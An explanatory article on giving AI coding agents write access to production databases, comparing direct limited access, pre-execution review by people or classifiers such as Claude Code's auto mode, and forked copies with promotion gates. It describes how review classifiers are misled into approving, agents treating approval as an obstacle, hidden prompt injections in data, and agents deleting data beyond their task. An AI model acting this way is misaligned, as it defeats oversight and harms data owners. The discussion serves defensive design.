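# Letting AI coding agents change production databases: forked copies, promotion gates and undo

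## What a coding agent does to a database, and three ways to let it

A database is an organised store of data that programs read and change. Most businesses keep theirs in tables, with a row for each customer or order and a column for each fact about it. The production database is the live one that real users and applications depend on. When somebody buys shoes online, the shop's website writes a row to it, and losing that row could mean losing the order. *Dev/prod parity*, a chapter of The Twelve-Factor App, a widely read set of rules for building web software, defines production as the running copy of an application that end users reach. Developers usually try out their work elsewhere first. A staging environment is a second installation of the application and its database, as much like production as the team can manage, where developers rehearse changes.

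AI coding agents now do some of this work. An agent is a language model that runs commands and queries by itself, in a loop, to finish a task. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its own coding agent, describes a loop with three phases. The agent gathers context, takes an action and verifies the result, sometimes repeating this for dozens of actions. In ordinary programming, a mistake is easy to undo because Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, and the user can go back to that version. Claude Code can't do the same for databases and other remote systems, and Anthropic leaves users to control its actions there through permission settings.

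*Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats the step from reading data to changing it as the main problem that agents pose for database research. Most data agents so far have only answered questions, and a wrong answer leaves the data unchanged. When an agent can write, the benefits build up slowly over many successful tasks, but a failure can be sudden, large and hard to reverse. Agents have already deleted production data. The paper infers that people will judge such systems by their worst case rather than their average. It supports this with research on how heavily people weigh losses, not with figures on how companies adopt agents, so the inference is best read as a plausible guess about buyers.

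### How an agent reaches the database

An application connects to its database with a connection string, a line of text that typically holds the server's address, the database name, a user name and a password. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database system, it might read `host=localhost dbname=shop user=app password=secret`, which follows one of the formats in *Database Connection Control Functions*. Any person or agent with that line has all of that user's rights in the database.

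The usual advice, given in The Twelve-Factor App's *Config*, is to keep database connection strings out of the code and in each environment's settings, since staging and production need different ones. A developer can then switch an application to another database without changing its code, as The Twelve-Factor App also requires. But one line of settings then determines whether a script runs on staging or production, and the script looks identical in both cases.

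Nobody has to give a coding agent a password when it runs on the command line. Anthropic says Claude Code can run any command its user could run. If a developer's laptop has a saved database login, a migration tool set up for production or an open session with a cloud provider, the agent can use them all.

A tool server is a narrower option, a program that offers the agent a set of operations, usually under a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL databases, publishes one. Its operations include `execute_sql`, which runs whatever query the agent writes, `apply_migration`, which changes the schema, and `pause_project`. Supabase recommends two settings that restrict the agent. A read-only setting runs queries as a database user without write permission and disables the other operations that make changes. A project setting confines the agent to one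 project; without it, the agent can access every project in the organisation.

Many companies rent their database servers, and programs can manage an entire server by sending commands to the provider's API. On AWS, Amazon's cloud service, one API call can delete the server. According to AWS's *DeleteDBInstance*, nobody can cancel the deletion once it begins, and AWS also deletes the automated backups by default. Manual snapshots survive. AWS takes a final snapshot unless the caller skips it, but AWS's own sample request skips it, so an agent that copied the sample would leave no final snapshot. Deletion protection, a setting on the server, blocks the call. According to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, the support team may be able to recover a server for up to six days after the request.

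An agent with no database login can still change data by using the application. Ang and colleagues describe a single web request that triggers server-side business logic, which launches background jobs, calls outside services, writes files and changes the database.

What a coding agent can change depends on how it connects. Through SQL, the language programs use to query most databases, it can alter rows and the schema (the definition of the tables, columns and constraints). Through a cloud provider's API, it can alter the server or remove it with everything on it.

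### Committing a change, and getting back from it

A transaction is a group of commands that take effect together or not at all. PostgreSQL's *Transactions* gives the example of a bank moving $100 from Alice to Bob. This takes four updates, one to each customer's balance and one to each branch's total, and the bank needs all four to happen or none. Committing a transaction makes its changes permanent and visible to other users. Until then, the transaction can be rolled back, which cancels everything it has done so far.

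The window for rolling back a change is often very short. According to PostgreSQL's *BEGIN*, the system works in autocommit mode unless the user explicitly opens a transaction, so each statement commits as soon as it finishes. If an agent sends a delete command on its own, it can't roll back the deletion after seeing the result.

A migration is a script that changes a schema and often rewrites existing rows to fit. This rewriting is called a backfill. *Backfill*, a glossary entry from the database vendor Xata, defines it as filling a new or transformed column with values derived from existing data. Some teams separate schema changes from backfills. For example, GitLab's *Batched background migrations* prohibits schema changes in the background jobs that rewrite large numbers of rows.

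Transactions also stop helping when a backfill is big. *Backfilling data*, from the documentation of the database library Ecto SQL, recommends running backfills outside a transaction, in throttled batches, because one long transaction locks the rows against other updates until it ends. Each batch then commits separately, so if somebody stops a backfill of 2 million rows after 1.2 million, those 1.2 million stay changed.

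After a commit, recovery depends on copies. A backup is a copy of the database from some past moment, and the write-ahead log is where the database system records every change in order. With both, an administrator can perform point-in-time recovery, which means restoring the backup and replaying the log up to a chosen moment, such as one second before a bad command. According to PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)*, this method can restore only the entire cluster, meaning every database that the server process manages, and not a single table.

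### A shop adds a loyalty tier

Take an invented online shop. Its production database holds 500 GB and receives 40 new orders a minute, or 57,600 a day. The customers table has 2 million rows of about 200 bytes each. That makes some 400 MB, less than a thousandth of the whole. The shop asks an agent to give every customer a loyalty tier: gold for anyone who spent $1,000 or more in the past year, silver from $300, bronze for the rest. Each customer's yearly spending already has a column of its own, so the job is a small schema change and a backfill, beginning like this:

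```
ALTER TABLE customers ADD COLUMN loyalty_tier text;
UPDATE customers SET loyalty_tier = 'gold'
  WHERE spent_last_year >= 1000;
```

Suppose the agent writes `>` instead of `>=`. Customers who spent exactly $1,000 end up in the silver tier, and one or two may complain. But the spending figures are intact, so a corrected update fixes the tiers without a backup.

Now suppose the agent tidies the table first so that the backfill has less to do. It classes 600,000 customers who have bought nothing for a year as inactive and deletes their rows. The orders table has a foreign key to the customers table, a rule that each order must belong to an existing customer. Years ago a developer set that rule to cascade, so deleting a customer also deletes the customer's orders. The command commits as it finishes. Those 600,000 people can no longer log in, and the shop has lost order records that it needs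 for its accounts.

The website keeps working for everyone else, so two hours pass before a complaint reaches the right person. By then 4,800 new orders have arrived. Point-in-time recovery to the moment before the deletion would restore the deleted rows but erase the new orders, unless somebody rebuilds the old state on a second server and copies the missing rows across.

The two commands are similar in length and difficulty. The shop can recompute the value that the wrong tier replaced, but the deleted records now exist only in a backup.

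### Three arrangements

Under direct write access, the agent has a login that can change production, and its commands run there as it issues them. The shop's agent would add the column, run the backfill, count the customers in each tier and report back, all on the live database. An administrator can still limit the login with a role, which PostgreSQL's *Glossary* defines as a collection of access privileges. For example, a role could allow updates to the customers table but no deletions from it. Some people have this arrangement without having chosen it. Supabase observes in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), without giving a count, that "vibe coders", who build software mostly by prompting a model, develop directly on production databases, and it advises against doing so.

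With review before execution, the agent still changes the production database, but each change waits for approval. A person or a program may review single commands or a whole migration script. Anthropic's Claude Code has several versions of this. In manual mode, the agent asks before it runs a shell command. In plan mode, it explores and proposes a plan without editing the source files. In auto mode, the default for interactive sessions in recent versions, a classifier checks most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones without asking the user. Teams that keep their migrations in files often review the whole script, with a colleague reading the file before a deployment system runs it. In the shop, the reviewer would see the delete command before it ran, but would have to recognise what it was about to do.

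Under fork and promotion, the agent works on a fork, a writable copy of the database that starts from its parent's state and then changes independently. Heroku, a cloud host, sells forks like this and recommends them for testing migrations. Vendors also call forks branches or clones, and some avoid duplicating the whole database by using copy-on-write, in which the copies share stored data until one of them changes it. The shop's agent could delete its 600,000 customer records on the fork without affecting shoppers. Somebody then produces a diff, a list of the differences between fork and parent, and the change must pass a gate, an automatic or human check, before it reaches production. Promotion brings the approved change into production by replaying the script, merging the rows or switching the application over to the fork.

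Production keeps changing while the agent works on its fork. If the agent takes an hour, the parent will have 2,400 orders that the fork lacks. Engineers call this growing difference drift. A fork also has no built-in gate. Supabase's tool server offers both `create_branch` and `merge_branch`, so the agent that made the fork can also promote it unless somebody puts a check between them.

Teams can combine these arrangements. The agent might work on a fork and have a person review the diff at the promotion gate. Or it might have direct access to a few columns that the shop can recompute, but need approval to delete anything.

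Supporters of the three arrangements disagree on four questions. Can the agent still reach production when it isn't supposed to, for example through a saved login or a call to the cloud provider? Do reviewers, human or automatic, notice a dangerous change among many routine ones? Does a migration that worked on a fork with little traffic also work in production, where it competes with 40 orders a minute for the same tables? And how much can the shop undo afterwards, when a deleted row may survive in a backup but an email congratulating a customer on gold status has already gone out?

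## The case for direct write access, with limits and recovery

Some database work has to happen on the live system. A runaway query, one that ties up the server for hours because somebody left out a condition, runs in a production session. A fork copies the data but not the sessions, so an agent has to cancel the query on production. Much of the work of ending an outage also has to happen there.

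Another argument for direct access is that small corrections don't need a fork. Suppose a customer of the shop mistyped her email address and can't log in. With direct access, the agent fixes it with one update. With a fork, the agent runs the update on a copy, somebody checks the diff, and then the same update runs on production. The shop therefore needs good permissions, transactions and backups either way. Once it has them, a fork adds delay and the extra step of applying the change to production, and the agent tests its change on rows that are already out of date.

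### A role that can change one column

Least privilege means giving each user only the rights its task requires. Suppose a developer has already added the loyalty tier column. An administrator could then create this role for the agent:

```
CREATE ROLE tier_agent LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT (id, spent_last_year, loyalty_tier),
      UPDATE (loyalty_tier)
  ON customers TO tier_agent;
```

The agent can now read three columns and write to one. PostgreSQL's *Privileges* explains why it needs read access: almost any update has to read columns to find the right rows. If the agent tries to delete a customer, it gets an error. It can't drop the table either. According to PostgreSQL's *GRANT*, only a table's owner can drop it or alter its definition, and nobody can grant that right separately.

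Administrators can easily grant more access than they intend. A role's rights are the sum of its own grants, those of any group it belongs to and those open to everyone. If an administrator lets the agent update a whole table and then revokes the right for its email column, the revocation has no effect. Superusers bypass the permission checks. If deletes cascade from customers to orders, a role that can delete customers can also delete their orders without any rights on the orders table. And database roles can't stop an agent that finds a cloud provider's token and uses it to delete the whole server.

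Migrations are harder to restrict than data fixes. PostgreSQL has no privilege for adding columns only, so to add the tier column itself, the agent would have to act as the table's owner, who can also drop the table. Owners can revoke their own right to delete rows, but they can also grant it back.

Some live repairs require few privileges. PostgreSQL's *Predefined Roles* describes `pg_signal_backend`, which lets a user cancel other users' queries or end their sessions, except those of superusers. An agent with this role could stop a runaway query without write access to any table, though it might still end the wrong session.

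People often advise limiting agents' privileges, but they interpret that advice loosely. *Protecting against Rogue Agents*, a blog post from DoltHub, which sells a database with version history, recommends that agents on any database connect as a user with limited privileges. In the post's demonstration, the agent's user has all privileges on the application's database, so the limit protects only the other databases on the server. The agent empties three tables when told to, and the developer recovers the rows by rewinding the database.

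### A transaction as a trial run

Within its permissions, an agent can try out a change before making it permanent. It opens a transaction, makes the change, inspects the result, and then commits or rolls back. The shop's agent could have tested its deletion like this:

```
BEGIN;
SELECT count(*) FROM orders;
DELETE FROM customers WHERE spent_last_year = 0;
SELECT count(*) FROM orders;
ROLLBACK;
```

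The delete command would report 600,000 rows, as the agent expected, because PostgreSQL doesn't include cascaded deletions in that number. Only comparing the two counts of the orders table would reveal the damage. A trial run on production uses real, current data, but the agent catches only the problems it thinks to check for.

Savepoints give the agent finer control by letting it roll back to a marker inside a transaction while keeping everything before it. But savepoints work in sequence. In the example in PostgreSQL's *SAVEPOINT*, the user undoes the third row and then the second. An agent that wants to compare gold tiers starting at $1,000 and $1,200 has to try one, note the result, undo it and try the other. A second agent can't test the alternative in parallel, because its update would wait for the first agent's locks. A colleague also can't see the new tiers on the website until the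 agent commits.

Those locks are the main drawback of a long trial run. Suppose the shop's checkout adds each purchase to the customer's yearly spending. If the agent has updated every customer's tier and then waits ten minutes for somebody to approve the commit, up to 400 orders could stall. Adding the column inside the same transaction would be worse, because PostgreSQL would then block even reads of the customers table until the transaction ended.

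A transaction can cause an outage without changing any data. *all your gucs in a row idle in transaction session timeout*, a blog post, describes a session that reads a table and then sits idle with its transaction open, keeping a weak lock on the table. A migration that needs a stronger lock queues behind it, every new query queues behind the migration, and the application goes down while the server is doing almost nothing. The post reports more than one such case in production. Agents seem prone to leaving transactions open this way, since they pause to think between commands and may stop to wait for a person.

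Open transactions also block clean-up. When PostgreSQL updates or deletes a row, it keeps the old version until a process called vacuum removes it. While a transaction that has written something stays open, vacuum can't remove any row version replaced or deleted after the transaction began, so tables grow. AWS warns customers about transactions left idle for more than 1,800 seconds, according to *Database has long running idle in transaction connection*.

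Timeouts help, but an administrator has to turn them on. pgEdge's *Client Connection Defaults*, a database company's copy of the PostgreSQL manual, lists limits on how long a statement may run, wait for a lock or leave a transaction idle, all of them off by default. The idle timer restarts after each command, so an agent that sends a command every four minutes never reaches a five-minute limit. PostgreSQL 17 added a limit on the length of the whole transaction. Any session can turn off the idle timeout, which is why the blog post calls it "a seatbelt for well-intentioned code, not a fence against hostile code".

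Rolling back a transaction doesn't reverse anything outside the database. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark with 36 workflows and 36 fault scenarios, tests how agents recover from failures. In one example, a payment service charges a customer but its reply gets lost, so the agent sees only a timeout. If the agent rolls back its database changes and retries, it may charge the customer twice.

### Undoing an agent's work automatically

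An agent could also act on a live system and let software undo its failed changes. In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built such a system for repairing cloud services. One agent detects a failure and another diagnoses it, both with read-only access. A third tries a repair, and a fourth undoes the repair if it makes things worse.

STRATUS records the state of the system before each repair and then runs up to 20 commands. It measures severity as a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service guarantees and failed machines. If severity is no higher than before, STRATUS keeps the repair. Otherwise, its undo agent reverses the recorded actions, starting with the most recent. In one of the paper's examples, severity rises from 15 to 22 during an upgrade but ends at 11, so STRATUS keeps the change. In another, a faulty software image raises severity from 15 to 30, and STRATUS undoes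 the change, bringing severity back to 15.

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on simulated cloud failures, using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. On a benchmark called AIOpsLab, STRATUS fixed 9 of 13 problems when it could undo failed repairs and retry, three when it could retry without undoing them, and two when it had a single attempt. On another benchmark, ITBench, it fixed 9 of 18 problems with or without undo. Restarting the failed components was enough in eight of those 18, though the researchers admit this may not work for real faults. The evidence that undo helps agents succeed therefore comes from a few problems in one benchmark.

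Moving the design to a busy database would be hard. STRATUS worked on Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many machines, and it changed settings and components rather than customer data. Its safety proof assumes that only one agent writes at a time and that undo restores the earlier state exactly. On the shop's database, restoring the earlier state exactly would erase any orders placed since then.

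Another weakness is that the health score would have missed the deletion. The shop's website kept working, so severity would have stayed the same and STRATUS would have kept the change. The shop could add its own measure, such as the number of orders. But another rule in STRATUS might have prevented the loss. It rejects destructive actions that can't be undone or replaces them with recoverable ones, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. For the shop, that would mean marking customers as inactive instead of deleting their rows.

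*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) applies a simpler version of the idea to files. Yan's program allows harmless commands and blocks any on a list of destructive commands. For anything else, it copies the agent's working folder, runs the command and restores the copy if the command ends with an error.

Yan's test was small, with ten scenarios, half of them designed to cause trouble, and a tiny language model of about 26 million parameters. In 80 attempts, the program blocked all 20 destructive commands, reversed all 20 failed changes and correctly let the other 40 commands finish. Installing a Python package took 6.51 seconds with the sandbox and 4.69 without it. Yan reports a 14.5% overhead, but those times imply about 39%.

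Most of the extra time went on copying a 250 MB folder. At the same speed, copying the shop's 500 GB before each command would take about an hour, although storage systems with quick snapshots could avoid most of that. The trigger for undo is a bigger problem, because the shop's deletion succeeded without an error and Yan's program would therefore have thrown away the copy. Yan acknowledges that restoring files can't unsend a web request or an email, and proposes that future versions learn the opposite of each outside action, such as shutting down a server the agent has just rented. The folder that Yan's program copies also wouldn't include a production database on another machine.

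Other researchers check actions before they run. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a filter that blocks an agent's action unless hand-written rules provide a good enough way to reverse it. They tested it with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business, mostly with weaker models, and one stronger model's score on the shop's tasks fell from 0.383 to 0.173. These scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so the filter may improve safety even though it clearly left some agents completing fewer tasks.

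*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) proposes letting a repair agent request only seven kinds of action, with a small program that checks each request before running it. Safety then doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. A database could offer something similar through stored functions. For example, the shop's agent might be able to call `set_loyalty_tier` but not write its own SQL.

Little of this has a track record in production. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of the research, recommends rollback of agents' actions, among other practices, but finds that the evidence for those practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

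### Where direct access is reasonable

How well the case holds up depends on the job. For the shop, it looks like this:

| Job | Right the agent needs | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel a runaway query | `pg_signal_backend` | Run the query again |
| Correct an email address | Update one column | Restore the old address, if the agent saved it |
| Fill in loyalty tiers | Update one column | Recompute them from spending |
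| Add the tier column | Own the table | Drop the column |
| Delete inactive customers | Delete customer rows | Recover them from a backup |

Cancelling a query, correcting an address and filling in the tiers all suit direct access, because the agent needs only narrow permissions and the shop can easily repair a mistake. Adding a column is easy to reverse, but it requires giving the agent far more power than the job needs. Deleting customers is unsuitable because it is hard to undo.

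DoltHub wants every agent to have a limited user, and Chen and colleagues allow an action only if it has an undo. For a database, this means that the agent's role can't own tables and the agent can't access a login with more privileges. The agent saves old values before overwriting them, works in short transactions with timeouts, and checks the result against something that would reveal a mistake, such as a count of related rows. It sends emails and makes payments only after the commit, and the organization has a backup that someone has tried to restore.

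## The case for reviewing each change before it runs

A deletion is hard to undo, but somebody can read the command before it runs. Supporters of review argue that if a careful reviewer stops the bad changes, a team doesn't need a forked copy of the database. Their argument depends on what the reviewer sees, which varies between forms of review.

### What each reviewer sees

The simplest form of review is a prompt before every command, as in Claude Code's manual mode. The user sees the exact command, but it may not show what will change in the database. For example, `psql -f add_tiers.sql` tells PostgreSQL's command-line program to run a file. If the file contains a deletion, the user has to open it to find out.

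Users can also require approval only for certain commands. Anthropic warns that such rules match the start of a command, so a rule for `git push` misses the same push written as `git -C <dir> push`. A rule for `psql` would likewise miss an agent that connects to the database from a Python script.

A plan review happens earlier, when the user reads the agent's plan in prose and can edit, reject or approve it. A step like "Remove inactive customers" is easier to notice in a five-line plan than in a long script. But the final SQL may not exist yet, so the plan may not reveal mistakes like `>` instead of `>=`. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, approving a plan also switches the session to another mode, often auto mode, so the user may never read the SQL.

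Many teams review the migration file in a pull request, a proposed code change that colleagues read before anyone merges it. GitLab's *Database Review Guidelines* set out a demanding version of this review. The author supplies the SQL for new or changed queries and their query plans, which show how the database will find and change the rows. For a data migration, the author also states roughly how many records it will modify or delete, what users would notice if it went wrong and, if it isn't reversible, how to recover the data. An automated job applies the migration and reverses it. One person then does a first review, and a second gives final approval. GitLab also has an AI reviewer, but it can't run query plans and its notes are only advice to the human reviewers.

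Linters, which look for known mistakes in code without running it, can do some of the checking. Squawk, a linter for PostgreSQL migrations, parses the SQL and checks it against a list of rules. For example, it warns that building an index in the ordinary way blocks updates to the table. It can post its warnings on the pull request. Whoever writes the migration, including an agent, can turn off any rule by adding a comment to the file, so reviewers should look for these comments.

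### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

A linter applies fixed rules to SQL, whereas a classifier model can judge any action, including a shell command or a call to a cloud provider, and can consider what the user asked for. Anthropic launched auto mode, which uses such a classifier, on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). It became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August, and later on every plan. The risk to production databases was one reason Anthropic built it. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists attempted migrations on a production database among its own incidents with agents.

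When the agent wants to do something, Claude Code goes through these steps:

1. It checks the user's own rules. A deny rule blocks the action, and an allow rule usually lets it through without the classifier. Auto mode suspends very broad allow rules, such as one that permits any Python script.
2. It allows most read-only actions and most edits to files in the working folder. The agent can therefore write a migration file without review.
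3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including the command that runs the migration. In Anthropic's original design, the classifier first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it examines the same input again and reasons before it decides.
4. The classifier applies rules written in ordinary English. Hard rules always block; the built-in one covers sending sensitive data outside. Softer rules, which cover production migrations, give way to listed exceptions or to a user who has asked for that exact action.
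5. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent learns why, usually from the name of the rule, and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in question. In an unattended run with nobody to ask, the action stays blocked and the agent carries on.

Anthropic's servers now run this check in many sessions. When Claude Code sends the request itself, the classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's actions, apart from simple lookups. Anthropic left out the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't use them to get an action approved, and left out the results of its commands because they might contain hostile instructions. Including both also made the classifier worse at catching agents that overstepped their instructions.

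This limits what the classifier can check in database work. Suppose the shop's agent counts the inactive customers, gets 600,000 and then issues the deletion. The classifier can read both commands but not the number. A team could get around this with a hook, a small program that runs after each command and can pass information to the classifier.

OpenAI made a different choice for its coding agent, Codex. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer typically sees the results of relevant commands and the agent's visible messages, and can run read-only checks, though it rarely does. It might therefore see the 600,000, but also any misleading text in the results. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, argue for a separate reviewer because an agent trained to finish its task may treat an approval step as an obstacle.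 They also report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect such systems ever to offer firm guarantees.

Much depends on how the classifier interprets the user's request. Under Anthropic's rules, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite a project's history, so "give every customer a loyalty tier" shouldn't authorise it to delete any customers. But when Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its classifier had let through, it found that the classifier had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission, so a casual "tidy the table first" could be enough for it to allow a dangerous change.

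Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "wait until I review the migration". The classifier enforces them, but a limit can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold. In the company's own trial, auto mode stopped 89% of planted dangerous commands, while paid testers stopped 13.6%. Even so, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

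### Why a team might not need a fork

Review takes less work to set up than a fork. Squawk installs with one command, the classifier comes with the agent, and a pull request needs only a colleague with time to read it. A fork needs somewhere to run, and somebody has to create it, control access to it and delete it afterwards.

A fork of production also gives the shop a second set of 2 million customers' personal details to protect, while a reviewer can often work without a copy, using the script and a few counts. Even with review, an agent that can read production can still read those details. In auto mode, administrators can name the databases that hold personal data and who may receive that data, and the classifier protects those databases.

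With review, the approved change runs once, on current data, so nobody has to merge an hour-old copy with the 2,400 orders that have arrived since. This is a strong argument against merging a fork's rows into production, but a weaker one against rerunning the fork's script there.

People also know things that no test covers. Suppose the shop sells shoes with a two-year guarantee. Customers who bought nothing this year may still return a pair, so the shop needs their records. If nobody has written a test for guarantee claims, the deletion could pass every test on a fork, but a colleague who handles returns would object at once. In a similar example from OpenAI, renaming a field looks like routine tidying but breaks other companies' programs, and an experienced reviewer remembers why the name has to stay. OpenAI's solution is to write such knowledge down as rules for an AI reviewer, which would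 help only with what somebody has thought to write down.

Finally, a reviewer can stop actions that a fork cannot contain, such as sending an email, issuing a refund or deleting a server. Some companies keep human approval for just these cases. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, who set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. It also describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who turns off auto mode and checks every call by hand when an agent works on production infrastructure. These stories are marketing, but the practice they describe is sensible because people review the few actions that are hardest to undo.

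### The loyalty tier under review

Suppose the shop's agent submits this migration:

```
ALTER TABLE customers ADD COLUMN loyalty_tier text;
DELETE FROM customers WHERE spent_last_year = 0;
UPDATE customers SET loyalty_tier = 'bronze'
  WHERE spent_last_year < 300;
UPDATE customers SET loyalty_tier = 'silver'
  WHERE spent_last_year >= 300 AND spent_last_year < 1000;
UPDATE customers SET loyalty_tier = 'gold';
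```

The last command has no `WHERE` clause, which limits a command to certain rows, so it would make every remaining customer gold. A program can detect this mistake from the command's text alone. *Update Without Filter Check*, a page on one linter's rule, rates it as high severity. safeupdate, an add-on for PostgreSQL, makes the database reject updates and deletions that have no `WHERE` clause, so it also works on commands that never appear in a file.

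These checks have gaps. The rule in eslint-plugin-postgresql's *postgresql/require-where-in-update* covers only plain updates, not more complicated ones such as those that begin by defining a temporary result. A condition that matches every row, such as `WHERE id > 0`, would also satisfy a rule that only requires a condition. None of these checks would flag the deletion, because it has a valid `WHERE` clause.

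A careful colleague would object to the migration because nobody asked the agent to delete anything. The colleague could then look up the orders table in the schema and find the cascade. GitLab's questions would expose the same problem, because the author would have to report that the migration deletes about 600,000 customers and explain how the shop could get them back.

So the agent removes the deletion and adds the missing condition. The script now looks correct but may still be wrong. Suppose the shop bought a competitor last spring and imported its 300,000 customers without their spending. Their `spent_last_year` is null, SQL's marker for a missing value. Comparing null with a number gives neither true nor false, so none of the three updates changes these customers' records and they get no tier. A reviewer who knows SQL might notice that the column allows nulls, but can't tell from the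 script whether it contains none or 300,000.

Reviewers can miss the same kind of problem in identifiers. In April 2022, engineers at Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, ran a script to delete an old app from customers' sites. According to Atlassian (2022), the team that requested the deletion had supplied the identifiers of whole sites instead of the app's, and the deletion service accepted either. Colleagues had reviewed the script, but they checked which operation it called and how, not what the identifiers referred to. Testing in staging didn't catch the mistake because the identifiers didn't exist there. The script deleted 883 sites in 23 minutes, and some customers waited up to 14 days to get theirs back.

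Both problems could be found without a fork. A read-only query on production would count the shop's nulls in seconds, and Atlassian could have looked up what a few of its identifiers referred to. But someone has to think of running these checks, and counting the nulls doesn't show how long the backfill will take. To measure running time, GitLab has developers run their migrations on a clone of its database, and a program posts the queries, running times and changes in size to the merge request for reviewers.

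## The case for giving the agent a fork

GitLab's developers test a migration on a clone after writing it. Supporters of forks want the agent to work on a copy from the start, where it can explore the data, make its mistakes and finish the job. They argue that a fork limits the damage from a failure and lets an agent try several solutions and keep the best.

### Limiting the loss

Ang and colleagues at Columbia University define the value of automation as its benefits minus its costs. Suppose each task saves the shop $50 of work, but one task in 10,000 destroys records worth $2 million. The average loss is then $200 a task, four times the saving. To save money on average, the shop would need an agent that failed less than once in 40,000 tasks. But if something capped the loss from each failure at $1,000, the original agent's failures would cost an average of 10 cents a task.

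By this arithmetic, a reliable enough agent pays off on average even without a cap on losses. But a shop that one such loss would bankrupt wouldn't survive to collect the later savings. For a small business, that is a better reason to cap the loss than the Columbia group's inference about how people judge such systems.

Ang and colleagues want the agent's environment to provide the cap, so that it holds whatever the agent does. On a fork, the shop's agent could delete every customer, drop the orders table or follow instructions that an attacker had hidden in a product review. The shop would throw the fork away and make another, losing perhaps an hour's work. Nobody has to predict the agent's behaviour, whereas a reviewer has to recognise each dangerous command, and even Anthropic's classifier missed some.

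### Where the limit stops

A fork limits only the damage an agent does through the fork. It doesn't limit the shop's total loss if the agent can cause harm in other ways, and creating a fork doesn't remove those. A production login saved on the developer's laptop still works, and so does a token for the cloud provider.

The application can also act on the outside world. If the agent runs the shop's website against the fork to test the new tiers, the website might email real customers about a gold status they don't have, because the fork contains their real addresses. Ang and colleagues accept that database branching is "necessary but not sufficient". They suggest that outside services offer versions an agent can experiment on, or that the environment imitate those services, for example by replaying earlier responses.

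Throwing away a fork also does not recover personal data that the agent has already sent elsewhere. The group proposes a separate safeguard for this, called data flow control, which restricts where data may go and in what form. In one example, an agent preparing taxes may report totals across people but never one person's receipts. The system builds such rules into each query, which barely slowed standard test queries on five database systems.

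Language models did much worse at enforcing a simple rule of this kind. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged 13 queries and scored only 0.4 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines missed violations and false alarms. They saw at most the first 100 rows of each result, so missing information may explain the low score as much as poor judgement does. Checking one query at a time can also miss violations that span several queries. An agent could ask for a department's total travel spending with and without one employee. Both totals obey the rule, but subtracting one from the other reveals what that employee spent.

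The hardest problem for the argument is promotion. Most changes are useful to the shop only once they reach production, where the fork no longer caps the damage. The script that deletes inactive customers runs on the fork without an error. If the gate lets it through, it deletes the same customers from the live database, and the worst case is as bad as under direct access. A gate that catches most dangerous changes makes this less likely but doesn't limit the damage when it happens. A gate that blocks every script that deletes rows would limit it, but the shop could enforce that rule without a fork by denying the agent permission to delete rows.

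A fork reduces the number of commands that touch production. Suppose the agent runs 60 commands in an hour and puts three of them in its final script. With direct access, any of the 60 could do harm, including a botched retry or a hasty cleanup. With a fork, 57 of them never reach the live database, and the reviewer can read the other three alongside the row counts they produced. A harmful final script still gets through unless somebody notices the problem.

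Some jobs need no promotion, such as reproducing a bug or comparing the speed of two queries. For these jobs, the bounded-loss argument holds almost completely, provided the agent is cut off from production and outside services.

### Trying several solutions

The second argument is that agents work by trial and error. In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, write that agents lack a developer's familiarity with a particular database and make up for it by trying things tirelessly. They call this agentic speculation. They imagine an airline's agent looking for a new crew for a delayed flight. It might prepare several rosters, each with dozens of updates to various databases, for a person to choose from. With forks, the agent could build all the rosters at once and discard the ones the person doesn't choose.

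The shop's agent could do the same with its two possible thresholds for gold, giving each its own fork. A manager could then browse both versions of the website side by side, which savepoints don't allow.

Liu and colleagues tested whether extra attempts help, using BIRD, a benchmark in which a model turns questions into SQL queries. In one test, several agents tried each question independently and another agent picked one of their answers. In another, a single agent kept querying until it was satisfied. Success rates rose by between 14% and 70% as the number of attempts or steps grew. The models, GPT-4o-mini and a small version of Qwen2.5-Coder, date from 2024, and stronger models may gain less because they answer more questions correctly the first time.

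More importantly, BIRD's questions only require reading data, so the agents needed no forks. The result supports repeated attempts in general, but it doesn't show that forks help when agents change data. Chen and colleagues' small test of STRATUS is more relevant because undoing bad repairs helped, but it involved no customer data.

Trying many versions also requires a good way to choose between them. Suppose the shop's agent writes five migrations, runs each on its own fork and keeps the one with the fastest backfill. If one of them first deletes 600,000 inactive customers, it will probably win, because it has only 1.4 million rows to update instead of 2 million. When the test is poor, extra attempts make the agent more likely to find a bad solution that passes.

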